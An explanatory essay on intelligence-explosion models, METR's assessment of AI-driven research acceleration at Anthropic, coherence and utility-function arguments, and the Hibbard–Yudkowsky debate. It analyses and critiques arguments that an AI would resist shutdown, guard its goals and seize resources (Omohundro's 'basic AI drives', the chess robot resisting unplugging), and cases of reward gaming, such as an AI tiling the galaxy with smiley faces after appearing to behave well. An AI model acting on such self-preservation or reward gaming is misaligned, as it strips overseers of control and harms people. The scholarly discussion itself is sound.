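The model makes infinite growth look more likely than it may be, because an exponent even slightly above 1 produces it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that other formulas grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. One is dA/dt = A log(A). If A starts at 2, it is about 7 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. A formula with a singularity may still accurately describe part of the growth, before some limit slows it.

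### From an exponent to something people can measure

Most recent work adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort and A is the quality of the software, usually measured by how little computing power it needs for a given result. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, β is above 0.

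With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, progress slows in percentage terms. But if AIs do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The exponent φ is then 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort.

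The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same computers can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires only twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, the same computers can run only 41% more researchers, and progress slows.

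In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with improvements in efficiency. Their central estimates were all above 1. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the 90% range ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data hardly constrained r.

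They acknowledged several weaknesses in this method. A count of papers on language omits work in other fields that language models depend on, such as a technique from computer vision. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Jones built his model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times within a few years.

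Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated r mainly from the computing power needed to run a finished model, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Efficiency in this sense grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold. Tadepalli compared this with earlier estimates, including one by Erdil and colleagues from the history of computer chess and one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

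| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 90% intervals and others 95%, but four of the five include 1.

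Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that AIs already do all the research. It adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must rise fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take over the remaining human tasks, people become the bottleneck. AI also has to become more efficient, because the same computers must cover more work as it takes over more tasks.

To estimate how fast that share rises, Tadepalli used tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That figure depends on the strong assumption that the lengths of real research tasks are distributed like those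 of the 96 tasks in METR's tests.

With these figures, the central estimate meets the second condition comfortably and the first only barely. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. Tadepalli warned against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, since the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. More usefully, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

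In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out an example of how fast progress might speed up if r is above 1. They used averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, and assumed full automation and no other bottlenecks. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

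That timing depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, but Ord and Tadepalli both assume λ can't exceed 1. Halving both λ and β leaves r the same, but a tenfold speedup then takes about 32 months.

Chan and colleagues also wrote that it was "frustratingly" unclear how A should weigh efficiency against new abilities. This is much the same problem as the missing unit in 2013. A model that counts researchers implies that enough mediocre ones can replace a genius, but Ho and Whitfill wrote that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord therefore prefers to call growth in efficiency a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

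### Limited computers and slow experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and software improvements don't produce more computers. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending that computing power contributes about two-thirds of research output and labor about one-third. In the formula they used, doubling the number of researchers without adding computers raises research output by only 26%. Adjusting for labor's share divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The highest, for language models, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

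The answer depends heavily on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) showed that if thinking is a poor substitute, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AIs there are. For an explosion to happen then, software progress would have to speed up further progress so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused one. The available data don't settle how good a substitute thinking is. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it may still be possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

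A shortage of computers could rule out endless acceleration and still allow a speedup that most people would find alarming. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard formula in which unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold and no further (2⁵, or 32, if computers and labor have equal weight). A year of progress at the present pace would then take about 12 days. With a somewhat different assumption about how well computers and labor can replace each other, the same formula gives a speedup of at most 2-fold.

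Time can also be a bottleneck. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose every generation takes three months and improves AI by a larger factor than the one before, first 2, then 4, 8 and 16. After a year AI is 1,024 times better, but it can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of generations fit into the time before then. Ord proved that becoming infinite by a particular date requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero. Companies can shorten that time by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how short it can get.

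Even without these bottlenecks, improvement must stop somewhere. Forethought assumed that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient after AI had automated AI research, equivalent to about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Where the limit lies in this wide range could matter more than whether growth is exponential until then.

Ho and Whitfill concluded that better statistical analysis of existing data would not help much and proposed experiments instead. For example, a company could give its researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much they discovered. This would measure the disputed effect directly, but testing ideas at full scale costs as much as training a leading model.

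### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

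Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that anything from 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising.

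METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. So readers can see the benchmark trend but have to take METR's word for much of the explanation.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may take far more than twice the research labor. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square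 of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settled on roughly 10 times, close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported informally. The estimate rests on simple assumptions, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing in early November, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from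 future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR's findings support part of what Yudkowsky argued in 2008, when he contrasted Engelbart's tools with tools that could think. At Anthropic, tools that do much of the researchers' work have apparently sped up the whole company's progress. Hanson doubted that an AI's self-improvement loop would be strong enough to overcome everything working against it, and that question is still open. If Cotra is right, ten times the labor has produced only twice the progress, the kind of diminishing return Hanson would expect.

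One doubling of the pace doesn't show whether r is above 1. In Jones's model, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, but as ideas get harder to find, the pace falls back towards its old level. It stays high only if effort keeps growing faster than before. Anthropic was also adding staff and computers throughout the year, so METR couldn't observe what AI would achieve with a fixed supply of both. Data from one company also don't show whether it could get far ahead of its rivals, which Hanson had considered very unlikely.

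### What "recursive self-improvement" means now

In 2026 people still use "recursive self-improvement" for different stages of automation. Ord deliberately applies the term to any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people do nearly all the work and the gains soon run out. Tadepalli likewise writes that some version of the loop already operates. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says that "we are not there yet". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "full RSI" may be less than a year away if current trends continue.

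The dispute over whether recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore largely about words. Ord and Anthropic could both accept the company's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They could also agree that people still direct the most important parts. The choice of term may still matter in law. Lorica (2026) asks in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* what should count as AI-driven self-improvement if governments are to regulate it.

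The phrase "intelligence explosion" is now similarly ambiguous. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Tadepalli means growth that, in the model, keeps accelerating without added computers or people. A 30-fold speedup that leveled off could meet the first definition but not the second, so two researchers could agree on exactly how AI will develop and still disagree about whether that includes an intelligence explosion.

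## Utility functions: a theorem about choices or a part inside the machine

In the 2000s, people trying to predict what an advanced AI would do often wrote that it would maximize a utility function. Economists use this term to describe an agent's choices, but on the mailing lists and blogs where people debated AI risk, it usually meant a part inside the machine. Some of the most alarming predictions relied on treating the two meanings as the same.

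### Three things called utility

A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts as if it wanted the room to be as close to 20 degrees as possible. Its behavior fits a utility function that gives lower numbers to temperatures further from 20. But inside there may be only a strip of metal that bends as it warms up.

A route planner contains a utility function in its code. Its programmers wrote a formula that gives every route a number of minutes, and the program picks the route with the lowest number. If you change the formula, you get different routes.

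For economists, a utility function need only be a set of numbers that an observer chooses to match an agent's behavior, as with the thermostat. Programmers usually mean a goal that the program itself consults, as the route planner does.

"Utility" also has an older meaning in ethics. For utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, it meant happiness or well-being, and the right action was the one that produced the most total utility. Eckersley connected this tradition with programming in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is AI with abilities as general as a person's). Ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems about goals that can't be reduced to one another, and Eckersley thought that a machine with a single written goal would face the same difficulty. His subtitle is advice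 about what to put in a program, so it doesn't conflict with the economists' theorem, in which the numbers can represent any consistent preferences, including cruel ones.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities. The theorem has four conditions.

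| Condition | What it requires | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent | Can't compare an heirloom with a sum of money, even if the sum rises a little |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Has preferences that go around in a circle |
| Independence | If you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when you would otherwise get Z in both cases | Prefers Rome to Paris, but prefers a coin flip between Paris and home to one between Rome and home |
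| Continuity | If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse | Refuses any risk of death, however small, for any prize |

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if you can give every outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

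Suppose Maria prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, and Paris to staying home. You let her choose between Paris for certain and a gamble that sends her to Rome if she wins and leaves her at home if she loses. She takes Paris when the chance of winning is 60% and the gamble when it is 80%. At 70% she doesn't mind which she gets.

You can now choose any number for home and any higher number for Rome. If you choose 0 and 1, Paris must be 0.7, because that is the average value of the gamble she considers equally good. You can then use these numbers to predict choices you haven't asked her about, such as the one in the last two columns.

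| Numbers you choose | Home | Paris | Rome | 80% chance of Paris, otherwise home | 60% chance of Rome, otherwise home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 0, Rome 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Home 20, Rome 120 | 20 | 90 | 120 | 76 | 80 |

Both rows predict that Maria will take the chance of Rome. Her choices determine only that Paris is 70% of the way from home to Rome. The starting point and the scale are arbitrary, so it means nothing that Rome's number is six times home's in the second row. You also can't add Maria's numbers to someone else's, as a utilitarian would need to. Her numbers don't have to measure enjoyment either, since she may want to go to Rome to look after a sick aunt.

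### How a money pump works

The theorem leaves open whether any real agent meets the conditions. The usual reason for expecting a capable one to meet them is that violating them can be expensive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an example at an AI conference in March 2008, in a talk he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, it goes like this:

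1. You are in Chicago and would rather be in New York, so you pay $100 to go there.
2. In New York you would rather be in Memphis, so you pay another $100.
3. In Memphis you would rather be in Chicago, so you pay $100 to go back.

Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and you pay $100 each time you move to a city you prefer. After three moves you are $300 poorer and back where you started, with the same reason to leave. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because it must give a preferred city a higher number, and Memphis would then need a higher number than itself.

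A similar trick works against some people who violate independence. Suppose Maria now has the preferences in the table of conditions and holds a ticket that gives her Rome if a coin lands heads and home if it lands tails. She pays $1 to exchange it for a ticket that gives her Paris instead of Rome on heads. If the coin lands tails, she stays home and has lost $1. If it lands heads, she pays another $1 to exchange Paris for Rome and has lost $2. Either way, she would have been better off keeping her first ticket.

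Both pumps work only on someone who accepts each trade without thinking about the next. If Maria foresees that she will switch back to Rome, she can refuse the first exchange. Somebody also has to offer the trades. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month, because evolution had not prepared it for car bumpers. He thought that competition removes only the weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses in advance. In 2008 he added that it would do so "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a condition that could leave many weaknesses in place.

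### From "as if" to a part worth protecting

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote about an AI's "supergoals", which it would value for their own sake, and the subgoals it would adopt to achieve them. Both were parts of the AI's design, and when he and others later adopted the economists' term "utility function", they often kept this programmers' meaning. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky made fun of people who claimed to have found the "amazingly simple utility function that is all you need to program" into a superintelligence. He objected to "simple" but not to the idea that a utility function is something you program. A comment from November 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, mentions goal systems with "terminal values that assign low utilities to making people unhappy". A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) made the meaning explicit by referring to "a future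 AI goal architecture realized by a utility function".

This usage is harmless if you are describing a machine you plan to build. It causes trouble when the theorem is supposed to show that every advanced AI will contain such a part. Omohundro's 2008 talk, a summary of his paper "The Basic AI Drives", makes the argument in about five steps:

1. An agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility", or others can exploit it.
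2. A self-improving AI will therefore remove its own inconsistencies.
3. It will expect later versions of itself to make further changes, so it will write down its goals clearly as a utility function.
4. A later version with a different utility function would work against the AI's present goals, so the AI will protect the function.
5. An AI that someone has switched off achieves nothing, and almost any goal is easier with more resources, so the AI will resist shutdown and acquire what it can.

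The theorem bears only on the first two steps. The third treats a description of behavior as a part of the machine. Omohundro had already conflated the two in the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), where he says that self-improving systems converge on an "architecture" that comes from von Neumann's economics. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns choices, so a lookup table and a planner that make the same choices have the same utility function even if their architectures differ.

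Omohundro did give a separate reason for the third step. The first AIs might have goals buried in a complicated algorithm, and a system could lose them by accident when it rewrote itself. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it assumes the AI can foresee the effects of rewriting itself and cares about results long afterwards.

Omohundro's main example was a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it could no longer play chess. This follows if its utility function is the total number of games it will ever win, as he had suggested in 2007. A program that cares only about winning the current game would have much less reason to protect itself. The chess programs that beat every human player don't try to stop anyone from closing them, since they choose among moves on a board and have no model of the computer they run on. They show that an AI can be superhuman at a task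 without having the kind of goal his argument requires, though they don't refute him, because he was talking about more powerful systems.

He also allowed for exceptions to the fourth step. In one, which he credited to Shulman, an AI might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show it to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

### Hanson's economic agents

Hanson published "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" on 9 December 2008, near the end of his debate with Yudkowsky. The title refers to the perfectly rational person in economic models. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson filled his analyses with little black boxes much like human beings. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economists' agents are not human enough. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people live forever, know everything and make no mistakes. "To a first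 approximation," he wrote, economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or human.

Like Hanson, Omohundro believed that Homo economicus would describe AIs better than it describes people. But Omohundro feared that AIs would behave like sociopaths, while Hanson expected them to trade and keep agreements. They could draw such different conclusions from the same model because it doesn't specify what agents want or their relative power. An agent that maximizes expected utility will respect your property if stealing it would leave the agent worse off, and otherwise might not. Omohundro himself thought that AIs would want something like constitutional protection for property rights, for their own safety.

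Yudkowsky wrote that if people were truly selfish, the economy would collapse or need vastly more policing. Hanson replied that it would need somewhat more, but not vastly more. A commenter objected that economists had studied how people behave, and said he would need extremely strong arguments before relying on old property rights to protect humans from superintelligent machines. This disagreement is about facts and would remain without the word "utility".

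### The robot that twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah challenged the idea that avoiding money pumps would make an AI pursue goals. He pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The robot does this perfectly, and nobody can pump money out of it by its own standards, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense.

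By the same reasoning, a traveler who pays to go around in circles may not be irrational. If they care about the journey as well as the destination, they may have got what they paid for. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of an ordinary flight home: "'Aha, I money pumped you!' says the airline, but you aren't worried."

The twitching robot's utility function is just a list of what it does. Yudkowsky's 2008 standard for optimization processes was that attributing a goal to something must shorten the description of its behavior. The list doesn't shorten the description, so by that standard it doesn't count as a goal. Yudkowsky could therefore accept Shah's mathematics and still deny that it described the machines he had in mind. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on LessWrong, took a similar position, calling the argument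 "technically sound" but incomplete.

If "has a utility function" means only that some set of numbers fits the behavior, everything has one, so arguing over whether an AI will have one is arguing about words. The claim that worried people, which doesn't need the term, is that a capable AI will try to bring about the same lasting results in many different situations and will work against anyone who gets in the way. The twitching robot shows that consistency alone doesn't establish this claim.

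In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) asked whether Shah and the people he was answering disagreed only about the meaning of "goal-directed". She concluded that they disagreed about more than the word, because their positions lead to different expectations about what AIs will physically do. In her view, consistency can make goal-directed behavior more likely without ruling out other behavior. An AI that already cares a little about results, but in conflicting ways, would get more of what it wants by resolving the conflicts. This seems right, but it assumes that the AI already cares about results.

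Shah didn't think goal-directed AI was unlikely. In a later discussion he wrote that the claim that an AI will be goal-directed needs a separate argument, and that there are plausible ones that don't depend on coherence. One is that developers train AI systems on tasks and score them on the results. A system that goes around in circles gets low scores, so training tends to change it, even if nobody ever tries to pump money out of it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) builds the assumption about results into the mathematics by considering only values that depend on a system's state at some final time. This excludes the robot's love of twitching.

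### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenged an earlier step in the argument. People concerned about AI had often cited theorems as showing that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

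Completeness is the condition that matters most here. In Thornley's example, you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. If you still have no preference, you have what he calls a preferential gap. No set of numbers can represent this, because the album would need the same number as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, and you prefer the egg with the dollar. Yet your preferences are not circular. Thornley thought that Omohundro had overlooked this possibility in trying to derive the theorem from the absence of exploitable weaknesses.

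A money pump can also exploit gaps in preferences. Suppose you own the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album for both. You have no preference, so you might agree. If they then offer you the egg alone for the album, you might agree again and end up a dollar poorer. But you don't have to make both trades. Thornley's solution is a rule that you never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You gave up the egg and the dollar, so you would refuse the egg alone. He proved that an agent who knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule.

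The rule makes your choices depend on what you have turned down before. Someone could still invent a utility function over whole histories to fit those choices, as Shah did for the twitching robot, but it wouldn't be a ranking of eggs and albums. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four conditions in 2022, but as Thornley noted, the money pumps for the three conditions other than completeness assume completeness.

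Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one in the comments. His proof concerns an agent that has a price for switching between any two possible worlds. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, and it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, then it won't go from the third back to the first for free. Thornley accepted the proof but said it ruled out only cyclic preferences, which is less than he meant by a coherence theorem. Shah acknowledged that he had assumed completeness, since his agent always has a price. He concluded that they agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether people had been making a major error. Whether "coherence theorems" exist had become a question of wording, though whether advanced AIs will have gaps in their preferences is still a substantive question. Thornley has since proposed building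 in such gaps deliberately, so that an AI has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one and wouldn't pay to change the time.

### What the theory predicts

In a 2021 discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. They debated the question at length without agreeing. Ngo suggested that economics might supply some. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who thought utility had "something to do with the human discipline called 'economics'" was thinking of it much too narrowly. He considered the Apollo program much deeper evidence, because people had reached the Moon even though evolution had shaped them to survive on the savanna.

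Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary examples: people want some things more than others, and they look for ways around regulations that stop them from making money. Ngo answered that everybody already knew these things, and that it is easy to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts you have already seen. Scientists guard against this by making predictions in advance. Yudkowsky thought advance predictions were too much to ask for, since natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimization processes that anyone can study.

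Ngo was right to ask, but the examples have a more serious problem, which is that they support a much weaker claim than the theorem's. Someone who travels in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago also wants some things more than others, and would look for a way around a regulation. Evidence that people pursue what they want therefore doesn't show that they meet the four conditions. By 2021 Yudkowsky was using "utility" to mean any process that weighs outcomes by how good and how likely they are, which is broader than either the economists' numbers or a function stored in a program.

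Ngo's summary, *3rd discussion*, compares this with the 2008 debate. He thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction then, recursive self-improvement, and was doing it again. AI had become much more capable through larger training runs, without rewriting itself. Yudkowsky answered that his old argument was about what happens after AI passes a certain level, and that he had failed to foresee an easier way to reach that level.

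He did predict that if you train "a large blob of layers" until it can solve many new kinds of problems, it will tend to weight aspects of outcomes and possible futures, and to multiply those weights, at least roughly, when it decides how to use limited resources. Large language models are blobs of layers in this sense, and researchers have begun to test how consistent the models' preferences are.

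### Asking language models what they prefer

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models choose between pairs of statements about the world. It then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. For comparison, a model that chose at random would have circular preferences among a quarter of all sets of three options.

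"Utility Engineering" concluded that the choices of larger models more closely resemble those of an agent with a well-defined utility function. Its results support that claim about behavior. But the paper also says that these utilities "provide an evaluative framework, or value system, to guide their actions". Omohundro made the same inference, from numbers that fit the choices to something inside that produces them. A good fit doesn't show that such a thing exists, since a utility function can also be fitted to the behavior of a thermostat.

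The experiment also can't show whether the models have gaps in their preferences. The researchers used decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a completely indifferent agent also has complete preferences, and a model with a gap will still pick one of two options when it has to. To detect a gap, they would have to improve one option slightly and ask again, as Thornley did with the dollar.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a related method. It introduced 100 "ladders", sets of statements that vary step by step, and looked for models that preferred A to B and an improved A to the original, but B to the improved A. It found current models less coherent than *Utility Engineering* had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to affect its coherence more than its size did. If so, some of that coherence comes from working out an answer on the spot rather than from looking up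 a fixed set of values.

Other researchers changed only how the choice was presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests in which 30 models chose between a short-term and a long-term option over 10 time horizons. The researchers swapped the order of the options, relabeled them from a and b to x and y, and put the question in eight contexts. The labels had almost no effect on most models at some horizons but more effect at others. Changing the context moved some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected other models.

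*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks the probabilities that models give to each possible answer against a list of rationality conditions. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the first should give each label a probability of one half. The study also borrows the term "completeness" for an index of how often a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model could score perfectly on this index and still be unable to compare the egg with the album.

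In August 2026, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* reported large inconsistencies in an audit that changed items and prices, with 96 cases in one test and 48 in another. The answers depended on the model and on how the researchers asked. But people are also inconsistent, and what they say they would pay changes with the wording. The researchers therefore thought that a designer who wants to replace human judges with a model should ask whether the model is less consistent than those judges.

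These results partly support Yudkowsky's prediction, since consistency has increased with model size, but many of the preferences are still too sensitive to wording for a single utility function to describe them well. They are a weaker test of Omohundro's argument, which was about systems that can find and remove their own inconsistencies. All five studies also rely on the choices models make when asked a question. A model could choose peace over war however the question is worded and never act on that preference, and a model that contradicts itself about lotteries could still spend days working around every obstacle to finish a task.

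## Happiness and reinforcement in the Hibbard–Yudkowsky exchange

Hibbard proposed giving AI a utility function that values human happiness, and he thought machines could learn from examples what happiness looks like. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. They argued about this on the SL4 mailing list, most fully in June 2006, and each thought the other had missed something obvious about how machines learn.

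### Hibbard's proposal

In supervised learning, people give a program examples with the correct answers attached, such as photographs labeled "happy" or "unhappy". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, in the hope that it will also label new photographs correctly. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a reward instead of correct answers. The reward is a number that is higher when the program does better, and training makes the program more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

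In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought laws were always ambiguous, and pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Under his proposal, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness rewarded the complex machines and unhappiness punished them.

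Hibbard saw some of the dangers, warning that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values that served their own interests.

### Mannequins, tanks and smiley faces

Yudkowsky was already attacking the idea in May 2003. In a passage that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI. The AI would appear to work until it was physically able to replace people with the mannequins.

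Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent mind would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. A baby starts by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother through a much richer picture of her. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. His example shows that simple values can grow into rich ones in a human brain, but not that they would do so in every intelligent machine.

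In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk that quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal. He wondered whether the trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If a superintelligence had that network's judgments as its values, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Such pictures would yield reward using far fewer resources than happy people would.

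Yudkowsky compared this to a story about the US Army, which he told at more length in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 post. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified 100 further photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and said it might not be true. But such failures do happen. One program trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

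### The messages of June 2006

On 5 June Hibbard made three objections. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and so would certainly not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. He also said Yudkowsky was criticizing an old idea, since in a 2004 paper he had replaced the hard-wired recognition with two learning processes that continued indefinitely. One would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognized. The other would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward.

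Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general, and that Hibbard hadn't described any method that avoided it. He argued that a young AI couldn't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have reason to teach it that they don't count. Once it could make them, their vast number would outweigh its trainers' frowns. The AI also wouldn't inspect its code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code."

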